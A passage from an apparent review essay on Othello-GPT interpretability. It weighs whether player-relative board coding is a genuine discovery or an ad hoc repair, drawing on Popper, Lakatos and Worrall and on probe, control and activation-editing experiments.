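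Goodman's symmetry also applies to description length, which depends on the words already in the language. A standard theorem limits this dependence: changing the language changes the length of any description by at most the length of the rules for translating between the two languages. For "black" and "mine", those rules fit in one short sentence, so the choice of language makes little difference. For v, they could be as long as a description of the network, and v would be simple only in a language that already had the network built in.

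### The network's own operations

A researcher can translate freely between "mine" and "black", but the two descriptions are not interchangeable for the network's weights. A neuron like the one Nanda studied for C0 can use the same fixed weights on both players' turns if its inputs are player-relative, but not if they are absolute, so only the player-relative description matches the neuron's arithmetic.

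The attention heads that attend only to every other move provide similar evidence. Nanda and colleagues report that in the first layer, heads 4 and 7 attend to the moves of the player who is about to play, and heads 1, 3 and 8 attend to the opponent's moves. A head that tracked Black would always attend to the odd-numbered moves.

This gives "natural" a meaning that doesn't depend on the observer's vocabulary. A variable is natural for a component if the component uses it directly, without first combining it with something else. This definition would also settle the distance example if we could see whether the later layers added the neuron's value to other terms, divided by it or took its square root.

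But this standard is weaker than it may seem, because it applies to one component at a time, and different parts of a network could use different variables. It also doesn't always favour linear codes. An attention head multiplies the information it copies by attention weights that depend on the input, so a transformer can do some multiplication without an MLP and may be able to use a code that requires it.

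The standard also requires examining the components, not just measuring a probe's accuracy. Even in the one neuron Nanda analysed closely, the player-relative directions left more than a third of the input weights unexplained. The remainder could be noise or part of a variable that nobody has identified yet.

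## Tests that separate a discovery from an ad hoc repair

Changing a hypothesis after a failed test can be a real advance, but the change is ad hoc if it removes the contrary result and yields no new testable prediction. Whether the Othello recoding is ad hoc therefore depends on what else it predicts and whether those predictions are true.

### When a change is ad hoc

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper allowed scientists to add an assumption to a failing theory only if it made the theory easier to refute. Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. Lorentz and FitzGerald explained the failure by supposing that moving objects shrink along their direction of travel. Popper gave this as an example of an unacceptable assumption because he thought it had no testable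 consequences. Adolf Grünbaum later pointed out that a version of the experiment with arms of unequal length should still have shown an effect, and Popper conceded the point. So a change can look ad hoc merely because nobody has worked out what it implies.

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Imre Lakatos (1970) imagined a physicist who finds a planet straying from the path that Newton's theory predicts. The physicist proposes that an unseen planet is pulling it. When a telescope finds nothing, he proposes that a dust cloud is hiding the second planet. When a satellite finds no cloud, he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Each proposal is testable, but Newton's theory never counts as refuted. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could do the same by proposing a new variable each time a linear probe fails. Lakatos called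 a change theoretically progressive if it predicts something new, empirically progressive if some of the new predictions turn out to be true, and degenerating if it fails either test.

Later philosophers asked whether data that scientists used to build a hypothesis can also support it. John Worrall, in *New Evidence for Old* (2002), argued that they can, but only in a limited way. Suppose a physicist assumes that light is a wave and calculates its wavelength from the spacing of the bands in an interference experiment. The spacing supports that wavelength, given that light is a wave. But it doesn't support the wave theory itself, because a different spacing would have led the physicist to a different wavelength, not to reject the theory. Worrall's criterion is whether the scientist used the data to build the hypothesis, not whether the scientist already knew about them.

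Nanda chose the new player-relative labels after seeing that the colours one neuron responded to swapped between odd and even moves. By Worrall's standard, that neuron supports player-relative coding only if we assume that the network has some linear code for the board. The probes' accuracy on all 64 squares is better evidence for that assumption, because Nanda had not used that accuracy to choose the labels and it could have been low.

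Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, compared a scientist who fits a hypothesis to all the data with one who fits it to some of the data and predicts the rest. The second scientist's success is more convincing because the first may have overfitted, meaning that the hypothesis captures noise. But if we can see that a hypothesis is simple compared with the data it fits, it matters much less whether the scientist thought of it before or after seeing the data. The odd/even rule has no adjustable numbers and has to work for dozens of discs in each of tens of thousands of positions, so overfitting is not a serious worry.

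### New games, new networks and new rules

The easiest test is to fix the new variable and then test the probe on data that wasn't used to choose that variable. Nanda and colleagues did this with 1,000 held-out games, but Garg ran a cleaner version three years after the labels were fixed. He generated 1,000 new random games and took eight positions from each. He used 60% of the games to fit the probes, 20% to choose the layer and the type of probe, and the remaining 20% for a single final test. The linear probe classified 74.5% of squares correctly with black/white labels and 98.6% with player-relative labels.

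Garg also kept all the positions from each game on the same side of the split. Li and colleagues instead split individual examples at random, so neighbouring positions from the same game could end up on both sides. This may have inflated their nonlinear probe's score, and it could partly explain why Garg's version reached only 89%.

The recoding also works in networks trained after Nanda proposed it. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, trained a network of the same design on 5 million games, and linear player-relative probes scored over 97% at each of the last four layers. Baldwin then applied the probes fitted at the other layers, without refitting, to the activations after layer 6. They did better there than on the layers they came from, so the directions for "mine" and "yours" must be similar throughout much of the network.

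In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, it deletes the trapped discs, and a player may move to any square next to a disc of their own. They trained networks on these games and found that linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" accurately in each game. The symmetry argument gives a reason to expect this, because swapping every disc's colour together with the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged under all of these rules. The result shows that player-relative coding works in the new games, but absolute coding might work in them too.

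None of these tests would rule out a variable defined as the sign of a random direction in the activations, so a recoding that passes them still needs other support.

### After a forced pass

Inputs on which two plausible recodings disagree provide better evidence. In Othello, for example, "mine" could mean the discs of the player to move, or it could mean black discs on odd moves and white discs on even ones. These definitions agree until a player has to pass, after which they give every disc opposite labels until the next pass.

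Nanda and colleagues labelled discs by odd and even timesteps, while Baldwin, and later Cao and colleagues, labelled them by the player actually about to move. None of the Othello studies discussed so far compares the two labellings on positions after a pass.

Such a comparison would be pointless if the network received a token for each pass. The pass would take up a place in the sequence, so Black would keep the odd places and the two definitions would never disagree. The papers differ on whether there is a token for passing. Li and colleagues list 60 tokens, one for each playable square, while Nanda and Baldwin both mention a 61st for passing. Garg states that the input does not mark passes. Baldwin also warns that after a pass one colour places two discs in a row, so the length of the sequence no longer shows whose turn it is. That warning would be wrong if the pass had its own place.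 The extra token therefore seems to exist in the vocabulary but not to appear when a player passes.

Researchers could fit a probe on positions before any pass, where the two labellings agree, and then score it under both labellings on positions after one pass. The two scores should be easy to tell apart, because the labellings then disagree about every disc. On a board with 60 discs and 4 empty squares, a probe that is right about every square under one labelling is right about only the 4 empty squares under the other.

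The published accuracies can't settle the question because positions where the two sets of labels disagree are too rare. Nanda and colleagues' best score was 99.6% with odd/even labels, and Cao and colleagues' was 99.48% with labels based on the actual player, so the two error rates add up to less than 1%. The labels disagree only after a pass, and passes mostly happen late in the game, when the board is nearly full. Unless the network stores the board in both codes, almost every square in such a position must count as an error in one paper or the other. If both test sets contain passes about equally often, these positions can make up only about 1% of each, and a probe could misread all of them and still score about 99% overall.

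The network's moves provide some indirect evidence. Garg found that its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of 58,992 positions, and in 98.67% of positions after a pass. If the network relied only on the move number, then immediately after a pass it would predict moves for the player who had just passed, and that player has no legal moves. So its output seems to take passes into account. But a cruder rule might also do well, since Nanda and colleagues note that each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. The network might also represent the board in odd/even terms and correct for the pass only when it predicts a move.

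The network may be using the move number to tell "mine" from "theirs". In a smaller replication with about 256 dimensions, *othello gpt 0* (2025) found that the position embedding, the vector that encodes a move's place in the sequence, seemed to record whether the move was "mine" or "theirs". The network gets this information without having to compute it, but the information is wrong after a player passes.

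Legal moves depend on whose turn it is, not on how many moves have been made, so the recoding predicts that the probe's directions follow the player to move rather than the timestep. This is a risky prediction in Popper's sense. If the directions followed the timestep instead, Nanda and colleagues' result would still hold for nearly all positions, but they would have found a shortcut that usually matches ownership.

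### Random networks and random recodings

A recoding might also succeed because the new labels are easier to predict, or because the probe can learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address the second possibility. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), they trained probes to read parts of speech from a language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and found that some popular probes with high accuracy had low selectivity.

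A control for the Othello recoding could replace the turn with a random rule. The player-relative label is s × p, the disc's colour times the turn, each coded as +1 or −1. For the control, toss a coin for each move number t to get a fixed sign c(t), and define the label as

r_c = s × c(t)

Suppose the network stores only ownership and the turn. If c(t) and p have the same sign on a given move, the control label equals the ownership label, and otherwise it is the reverse. Over 59 moves, a random rule or its opposite will match the turn on about 33 moves, or 55%. A linear probe that reads ownership perfectly should then be right about roughly 55% of discs. With 47% of squares empty, its overall accuracy would be

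0.47 + 0.53 × 0.55 ≈ 76%

Nobody seems to have run the random-rule control on Othello-GPT. However, absolute coding is the special case in which c(t) is the same on every move, and the linear probe scored about 75% on it. If random rules scored about the same, the selectivity of the player-relative probe would be about 23 percentage points. Testing a few dozen random rules would show whether the odd/even rule is as exceptional as the theory implies. If many of them also reached 95%, the success of "mine" would mean very little.

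The other standard control is a network with random weights. Nanda and colleagues report accuracies between 33.9% and 37% for it, compared with 99% for the trained network. This result is hard to interpret because always answering "empty" would score higher than the random network. Li and colleagues' footnote implies an accuracy of 53% for that constant answer, while Garg gives 46%.

The paper doesn't explain why the numbers are all close to one third, which is what a probe would score if it spread its answers evenly over the three labels regardless of the board. This could happen if the fitting had failed, or if the researchers had applied the trained network's probes to the random one, although they report training a probe on the random network. They could also have averaged the accuracy over the three labels, in which case a constant guess would score 33.3%. But the other rows look like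 ordinary accuracies, so they would have had to use a different measure for this row alone.

A working control would probably give a much higher score. Li and colleagues' linear black/white probe got 71% to 73% of squares right on a random network, mostly by detecting which squares were empty. The recoding doesn't change which squares are empty, so a player-relative probe should do about as well, which makes the fair comparison roughly 73% against 99%.

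Garg provides better evidence that the new labels are not simply easier to predict. His classifiers that used summaries of the moves instead of the network did about equally well under both sets of labels, even when given only the square and the move number (62% for both). The largest gap was for linear classifiers that were also told who had placed each disc, which scored 76% with absolute coding and 80% with player-relative coding. The linear probe on the network gained 24 points from the same change of labels, so at most a small part of that gain can come from easier labels.

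### Editing the turn

According to the player-relative account, a disc's colour is the product of two stored values, ownership and the turn, so researchers should be able to edit each one separately and get different effects. Nanda and colleagues tested ownership by editing single discs, and Baldwin tested the turn.

If the network encodes who owns each disc, changing the turn after it has computed ownership should not affect the predicted moves, because the legal moves depend only on ownership. Before that point, the network still uses the turn to determine which earlier moves were the mover's own, so changing it should reverse the owner of every disc and make the network predict the other player's moves. If the network instead stored absolute colours and combined them with the turn at the end, a late change would be enough to switch the predictions to the other player.

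Baldwin trained linear probes to read the colour of the next player, and they quickly reached over 99% accuracy. If passes affect only about 1% of positions, a probe could get this score from the move number alone. The directions for "Black to play" and "White to play" were almost exact opposites. Baldwin added a large multiple of the "Black to play" direction to the residual stream to change White's turn into Black's.

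In a typical example, Baldwin made the edit after the first layer. The moves to which the network then gave high probability were right for the other player, except for two illegal ones. The board read by the ownership probes did not change immediately. It moved towards a reversed board over the middle layers, but some discs kept their old owner. Edits after the third layer still gave a reasonable result, even though the network had to rebuild a board it had already partly computed.

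Baldwin also tried turn edits in many positions. Edits in the first layer gave the best average result, and edits in later layers needed a larger coefficient to change the predictions. This fits the player-relative account, in which the turn matters mainly while the network is computing ownership. It fits less well with an account in which the network represents absolute colours and combines them with the turn only at the end. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because a large enough vector can disrupt a network regardless of what the vector represents.

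The edits failed in the first few moves of the game. The size of the activations may be part of the reason. Nanda noticed that in the original network the activation vector at the first move is about 20 times as long as at any other, so adding a vector of ordinary size would hardly change it. That would not explain the failures on later moves.

The reversal may be imperfect because the edit comes too late. If Baldwin's network, like the original, has first-layer attention heads that track only one player's moves, an edit after that layer leaves their output based on the old turn. Later layers would then receive conflicting information about who played which disc. Editing the turn before the first layer would test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that ownership and the turn are less separate than the formula implies.

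Another of Baldwin's experiments bears on whether the later layers need the turn at all. Instead of editing one disc, Baldwin replaced the entire activation vector with one calculated from a board in a different game. If W is the linear probe's table of weights and ℓ is the list of scores that the probe should give for the new board, the replacement is

x′ = W⁺ℓ

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, which finds the shortest vector that comes as close as possible to producing those scores. This vector contains nothing outside the directions that the ownership probe reads. It therefore has no separate record of whose turn it is, although the turn's direction might overlap with the others. In the example Baldwin shows, the network still clearly separated the legal moves on the new board from the illegal ones. In about 28,000 tests, the replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5. After earlier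 layers, the network tended to restore the original board. Later attention heads can still bring in information from earlier moves, but the result suggests that ownership alone is nearly sufficient for choosing legal moves.

A variable that a probe reads accurately can still fail this kind of test. Baldwin trained another network on games in which each player preferred moves near one corner of the board and chose the available move closest to it 80% of the time. Linear probes identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy. But probes on the original network, which had not been trained on such games, reached 93%, because a concentration of discs near a corner is a good clue. Editing the preference sometimes changed the network's top-ranked move, but Baldwin could not reverse the preference completely. The edit also immediately disturbed the network's record of the board. The turn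 edits did not, and although imperfect, they came much closer to changing one variable without affecting the other.

### Findings that played no part in choosing the labels

Lakatos and Worrall would both credit the recoding for facts that it explains but that nobody used to construct it. The best candidate is the behaviour of the attention heads that follow only one player. Nanda had already seen such heads when he thought of the new labels, but on Worrall's view that doesn't disqualify them as evidence, because he didn't use them to construct the labels.

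Nanda and colleagues later tested how these heads contribute to the board. They took 4,569 partial games that included a particular move, such as A4, and built matching games with a different move in its place. They then measured how much each first-layer head changed the probe's estimate that A4 was empty. Different heads were responsible depending on whether the player about to move or the opponent had played A4. One would expect this of a network that computes the board from the players' relative roles. The result doesn't resolve the forced-pass case, though, because heads that strictly alternate between positions would follow the timestep.

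Nanda and colleagues also found a linear code for whether the latest move had flipped a disc. They trained probes to classify each square as "flipped" or "not flipped" and scored them by F1 because flips are rare. The score rose from 74.76% at layer 0 to a peak of 97.13% at layer 5, in the paper's layer numbering. They then subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just flipped from the activations. If the network uses this information, it should predict moves as though the flip had not happened. Measured against those moves, the average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486.

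"Flipped" is defined without reference to either coding, so the probe's accuracy alone doesn't favour one over the other. The edit somewhat favours the "mine"/"yours" coding. A disc that has just flipped belongs to the player who made the last move, so undoing the flip always turns "yours" into "mine" from the next player's viewpoint. One fixed direction can make that change on every turn. It can't do so in the black/white coding, because undoing the flip means changing black to white after Black's move and white to black after White's.

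However, this evidence may overlap with the earlier disc edits. Every flipped disc is also "yours", so the "flipped" direction may contain some of the "yours" direction, and subtracting it could change the disc's owner without involving any separate record of flips. This edit removed 71% of the errors, compared with 96% for the ordinary ownership edit, so it could be a weaker version of that edit. To test this, researchers could remove the "yours" component from the "flipped" direction and repeat the edit. The probe's high F1 still suggests that the network stores more than ownership, since most of the opponent's discs on a typical board have not just flipped.

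Nanda and colleagues called the "flipped" code unexpected. The recoding helped them look for it but didn't imply that they would find it. In Lakatos's terms, the discovery is more a sign of a productive research programme than a confirmed prediction.

A later finding concerns the relation between squares. The ordinary probe has three directions for each of 64 squares, 192 in all, and nothing forces the directions for different squares to have anything in common. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* replaced them with a probe that learns one vector rₛ for each square, one vector f_c for each of "mine", "yours" and "empty", and a linear map M from the activations x to a matrix. The score for state c on square s is

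rₛᵀ M(x) f_c

This probe, which must use the same three state vectors for every square on the board, reached 99% accuracy as long as those vectors had at least two dimensions. One dimension mainly separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated "mine" from "yours". The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface that reflected the board's rows and columns. The 192 directions calculated from the largest version of the probe were almost identical to those of separately trained linear probes.

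Such regularity would be surprising if "mine" were an artificial label that happened to be readable on each square for a different reason. But the probe used the same odd/even labels as before, so the experiment does not help choose between the timestep and the player. The surface may also be smooth partly because neighbouring squares tend to have related states in the games.

The directions also work across different rules. Chawla and colleagues trained each network on both ordinary Othello and one of its variants, fitted probes on one game, and used the probes' directions to edit the represented board in the other. These edits were almost as effective as edits with the matching probe, even for the variant that deletes discs, where the raw directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67 with those for ordinary Othello. We would have no reason to expect a label chosen only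 to repair the original result to carry over to another game. However, the networks learned both games together, which may have made a shared code more likely.

### Predictions made in advance

A dated prediction of the new variable would be the clearest defence against the charge of an ad hoc repair, but there is none for Othello. The closest is Olah's expectation that the representation would be linear, when Wattenberg expected a nonlinear one. Nanda says that Olah "pre-registered" his view, but Nanda learned of Olah and Wattenberg's discussion afterwards and gives no date or written record.

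The disagreement shows that a linear code was not a foregone conclusion, because Wattenberg had worked on the original experiments and knew the network well. If everyone had made the same prediction, we would have learned less about the idea behind it.

Olah's prediction, as Nanda reports it, named no variable, so it was less risky than it sounds. Popper pointed out that finding an example can confirm a claim of the form "there is something with this property", but failing to find one can't refute it. If the player-relative probe had also failed, Olah could have said that the right variable hadn't been found yet. His success therefore counts in favour of looking for linear codes, but it gives little support to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and it couldn't support player-relative coding in particular.

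Nanda predicted more specifically that if a linear probe can read a feature and the network uses that feature, then changing the activations along the probe's direction should change the network's output. Once he had the directions for "mine", he tested this by reversing a disc's value, which worked well in his first case. Larger experiments by Nanda and colleagues confirmed the prediction. The black/white result gave no reason to expect such a simple edit to work, so this is the episode's best example of an empirically progressive step.

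Nanda and colleagues also report a prediction that failed. If the network computes legal moves from its representation of the board, it should get the board right at an earlier layer than the moves. But they found that from about the middle of the game it sometimes got the moves right first, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler methods are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the moves in these later positions, so the network was using it even then. The failure limits how much of the network's behaviour the board representation can explain, but it doesn't favour absolute coding.

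The table shows how the Othello recoding has done on each test and what remains to be checked.

| Test | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the labels, then score fresh data | Garg: 98.6% for player-relative labels, 74.5% for black/white; the labels also work in new networks and under changed rules | Cannot expose a variable defined from the activations themselves |
| Compare the player to move with the timestep after a forced pass | Not run; the network's top move is legal in 98.67% of positions after a pass | Accuracy under each labelling on those positions |
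| Compare with a random network and random recodings | The published random-network scores are too low to use; move summaries predict both sets of labels about equally well | A working random-network control, and probes for random sign rules |
| Edit ownership and the turn separately | Ownership edits work; Baldwin's early turn edits mostly work, but reverse the board imperfectly | A count of how many discs change owner, and turn edits before the first layer |
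| Look for findings that nobody used to choose the labels | Heads that follow one player; "flipped" directions with F1 up to 97%; structure shared between squares | The "flipped" edit with any overlap with "yours" removed |
| Check predictions made beforehand | Olah expected a linear code and Wattenberg a nonlinear one, according to Nanda | A dated prediction that names the variable |

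## Rival descriptions of what the Othello network encodes

Most of the tests so far compare player-relative coding with black-and-white coding. Other researchers have described Othello-GPT without using either, for example as a collection of local rules or as a system that sorts boards by their legal moves. Such a description might compete with player-relative coding. But both could be true if the description explains how the network computes who owns each disc, or what the network does with the result.

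### Legal moves that settle before the board

Late in the game, the network sometimes gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Nanda and colleagues found this by comparing two layers for each position. One was the first layer at which their linear probes classified all 64 squares correctly. The other was the first layer at which the N highest-scoring moves were exactly the N legal ones. To get move scores at every layer, they applied the network's final step, which turns activations into a score for each move, to each layer's activations.

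The comparison is stricter for the board than for the moves. If a probe is right about 99% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right only 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53% of the time. The moves are also easier to guess when few squares are empty. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser standards, one requiring 90% of the squares and the other only the discs that make each legal move legal. The moves still often appeared in an earlier layer than the board. The misaligned layers in their accuracy table can't explain this, because the same error in this comparison would make boards seem ready one layer too early and so hide such cases.

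The network probably has a quicker way to find legal moves late in the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it might combine whether a square is empty with simple features, such as whether the mover's discs surround it. The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game. It is unclear whether the network computes the board state less accurately because it has a shortcut, or learned a shortcut because it had difficulty computing it.

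The model's board representation still affects the output in this part of the game, since edits to its discs after move 30 removed 94% of the errors. Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations. Several circuits may work in parallel, or early layers may compute a rough prediction that later layers correct using the board. But they chose the positions for these edits by move number, not by whether the move predictions had settled before the board representation, so the edits may have worked mainly where the board settled first.

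The shortcut is another part of the network and is compatible with player-relative coding. A feature like "surrounded by the mover's discs" would itself be player-relative. Researchers could test whether the board matters in positions where the shortcut has already succeeded by repeating the edits only in those positions, and only in layers after the one where the moves become correct.

### A collection of local rules

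Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked at how the network computes the board. They found a neuron in the second layer that pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when B4 and C4 are occupied and the latest move was A4.

The rule is a reasonable guess. If the move captured the discs on B4 and C4, they and the flanking disc on D4 now belong to the player who has just moved, so all three are "yours" from the next player's viewpoint. But the neuron doesn't depend on who owned the discs, so it also fires when B4 or C4 is "mine". In those cases, the network doesn't get these squares right until later layers correct them.

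Lin and colleagues conjecture that the network computes ownership by adding up many fallible rules of this kind, which would explain why its record of a square often swings back and forth in the early layers. But they describe only one such rule in detail. The note that traces it, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, calls the general hypothesis natural but does not verify it.

Lin and colleagues have broader evidence about how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that make a move legal, and looked for neurons that are active when any of a group of patterns for the same move is present. Counting only neurons in layers 4 to 6 with an F1 score above 0.99, they found a match for 75.2% of the patterns. Without the layer restriction and with a threshold of 0.9, they matched 90.6%.

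The real coverage may be higher, because the total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for moves on the four central squares, which are never empty. If none of those 76 counted as matched, the neurons cover 81% and 98% of the remaining 960 patterns.

Deleting these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, deleting them raised the corresponding move's probability by 15%, so the neurons there normally lower it. Lin and colleagues suspect that these last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, because every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

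Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons with decision trees, which predict a value from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree predicted one neuron's activation from the state of every square ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), the latest move and the discs it had flipped, using at most four questions per prediction. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they deleted the neurons instead, the network's performance dropped sharply.

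They also tested whether the neurons work as the trees describe. For each square, they chose two three-square patterns that make it a legal move, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They deleted the neurons for one pattern, then compared positions that contained only that pattern (targets) with positions that contained only the other (controls). Across all squares except the 12 next to the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of target positions and 0.76% of control positions.

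The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons are specific. But in over 90% of target positions, the move kept a larger share of its probability, so Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also predict these moves.

Copying may be one way the network computes the board without local rules. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Jim Maar proposes that attention layers copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, and calls this a rough approximation of what happens. Maar also disproved a theory of how the MLPs compute flips, which may be mild evidence against Lin and colleagues' account of individual neurons. In player-relative terms, the network could copy ownership from two moves ago unchanged, but would have to reverse it when copying from one move ago. Attention heads that attend only to every other move would make that easy.

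The distinction between rules and an algorithm is also not sharp. One reply to Lin and colleagues points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves uses a few nested loops to run a long series of local checks. If all the checks ran at once, the loops would disappear and the program would look like a collection of unrelated rules. On this view, the network has learned an algorithm if some short description generates all its rules.

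Another reply is that the network might be unable to use a tidier method. Updating the board move by move can take up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. Its record of the previous board is complete only in the later layers, and a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so the network can't start from that finished record and has to work from partial estimates.

The local rules are an alternative to the idea that the network has one general procedure for computing the board, but they are compatible with player-relative coding. The A4 neuron, like the "flipped" direction, supports player-relative coding because one fixed direction can mark captured discs as "yours" on every turn but can't indicate their colour.

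The decision trees do not independently support the ownership description, because Singh and colleagues gave them no black or white labels to choose from. The researchers could fit the same trees to black, white and whose turn it is. Identifying a four-square pattern would then take five questions, one more than the trees allow, so the trees should do worse if the neurons follow ownership. To test the rules, researchers could look at positions where a rule gives the wrong answer, such as when A4 captured nothing on a row that was already occupied. If the network relies on local rules, its early errors should cluster in those positions.

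### Boards grouped by their legal moves

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a trained network carries over to new tasks, rather than what a probe can read from it. They trained several kinds of network on Othello, including a 12-layer transformer whose top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time.

Their method is to teach a network an arbitrary fact about a few boards and see how it generalises. They collected 210 openings of ten moves that all lead to the same board, so that the openings often pass through the same boards on the way. They gave each distinct board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the network further on 100 labelled examples. Then they recorded its predictions for the other inputs. They did this with 100 different random labellings and calculated two scores:

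R-IB = P(same prediction | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

Both measures are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that generalises by board should treat two move sequences alike if they reach the same board, and its predictions for sequences that reach different boards should agree only by chance.

The table gives the transformer's two scores and its accuracy after further training on three real tasks about the board. "Untrained" means the network started these tasks from random weights.

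| | Untrained | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| D-IB | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| More black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| More black discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Colour balance along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning Othello didn't improve the first score, and it lowered the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't generalise by board, and suggest that it groups boards by their legal next moves. Their evidence is that, among pairs of different boards, D-IB was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. This gap was statistically significant, and the other networks had a gap too.

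However, the grouping can explain very little of the low score, because the network fails to separate boards about as often when pairs with the same legal moves are excluded. The D-IB is 0.624 over all pairs and 0.625 over pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves can make up only about 1% of the total.

The gap has another possible explanation. Two boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common than two boards chosen at random. A network that generalised from each board to similar boards would therefore also treat boards with the same legal moves more alike, even if it didn't group boards by legal moves. Vafa and colleagues didn't match the pairs for similarity.

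The last three rows of the table suggest otherwise. Counting black and white discs requires information about all of them, including those that don't affect the next move. The 20-point rise in accuracy would be hard to explain if the network had learned only which moves are legal.

Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better scores also learn these board tasks better. They combine the two scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 with accuracy on the three tasks, but omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks (five types, each trained and untrained) gives the same sizes but negative signs, meaning that networks with better scores tended to learn the tasks worse. Much of this effect comes from an untrained recurrent network with an extreme score, but without it the correlations are still between about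 −0.4 and −0.6.

These problems weaken the case that the scores measure whether the network generalises by board, though they don't show that it does. The test also covers only the first ten moves, from openings that end on a single board. The results don't contradict *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, which reaches a more favourable conclusion by comparing the networks' internal features.

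Vafa and colleagues' test can't distinguish absolute from player-relative coding, as they acknowledge, because it depends only on whether two boards are the same. The test does challenge the broader claim that the network uses the board as the basic state of the game. Grouping boards by legal moves is too coarse to describe the activations, since probes can also read discs that don't affect the next move, but it could still describe what the network can most easily reuse.

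The games in *MetaOthello* would allow a better test, because Chawla and colleagues define the rule for legal moves separately from the rule for updating the board. Researchers could train a network on each of two games that share an update rule, then compare how the networks represent pairs of boards that have the same legal moves in one game and different ones in the other. The two boards in a pair would be equally similar in both games, so if the networks grouped them differently, similarity couldn't be the reason.

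### Square parts and colour parts

The probe in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* keeps player-relative coding but builds its directions from one vector rₛ per square and one vector f_c per state. It relies on a tensor product representation, which stores pairings, in this case of squares with their states. Multiplying every number in a square's vector by every number in a state's vector gives a table, rₛf_cᵀ, and the board is the sum of 64 such tables:

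B = Σₛ rₛ f_c(s)ᵀ

where c(s) is the state of square s. If the square vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, multiplying B by rₛ removes every other square and leaves the state vector for s. The linear map in the probe estimates B from the activations.

This is still a linear probe. If the state vectors have two numbers each, the direction for state c on square s works out as

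wₛ,c = f_c,₁ uₛ + f_c,₂ vₛ

where uₛ and vₛ are two directions for the square, both computed from rₛ. The two numbers f_c,₁ and f_c,₂ depend only on the state, so every square mixes its directions in the same way.

So far this factorisation adds almost nothing to a separate probe for each square. Only the differences between the three scores affect the answer, so two directions per square are enough. If the square vectors have 64 numbers each, every square can have its own independent pair of directions, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg show that the result is the ordinary probe in another form. The factorisation becomes a constraint when the vectors are shorter. With 52 numbers, the squares have to share components, yet accuracy remains at 99%.

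The factored probe has about 14% fewer weights than the ordinary probe needs. It has 56,582 weights and the ordinary probe has 98,304, but a third of the ordinary probe's weights are redundant because two directions per square are enough, so it needs only 65,536. When a standard method compressed the ordinary probe to the same number of weights as the factored probe, it reached only 85% accuracy, and it needed about 50% more weights to reach 99%. That comparison favours the factored probe because the researchers trained it in its compressed form but did not retrain the ordinary probe after compressing it.

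The square vectors provide better evidence. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. To test how much of this pattern comes from the boards alone, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg kept the same boards but replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and state. The 54% fell to 24%, and with random boards it was 3%. The games therefore account for part of the pattern, but the network's activations add to it. Rules like the one for A4, which update several squares in a line together, might be one reason.

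The factorisation refines player-relative coding by describing how the directions for "mine" and "yours" on different squares are related. It doesn't show that the network handles squares and states separately, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg don't claim that it does. Edits through the factored probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several discs at once, but so did edits through the ordinary probe.

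A stricter test would withhold the labels for who owns the discs on a few squares. Researchers could learn the shared parts from the other squares, then find the vectors for these few using only the labels "empty" and "occupied". The factorisation would then predict a "mine" direction for each of these squares without any labelled examples of it, which separate probes can't do. If adding that direction to the activations produced the right legal moves, the shared parts would be more than a compact summary of the probe.

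## The same move in chess, language and recurrent models

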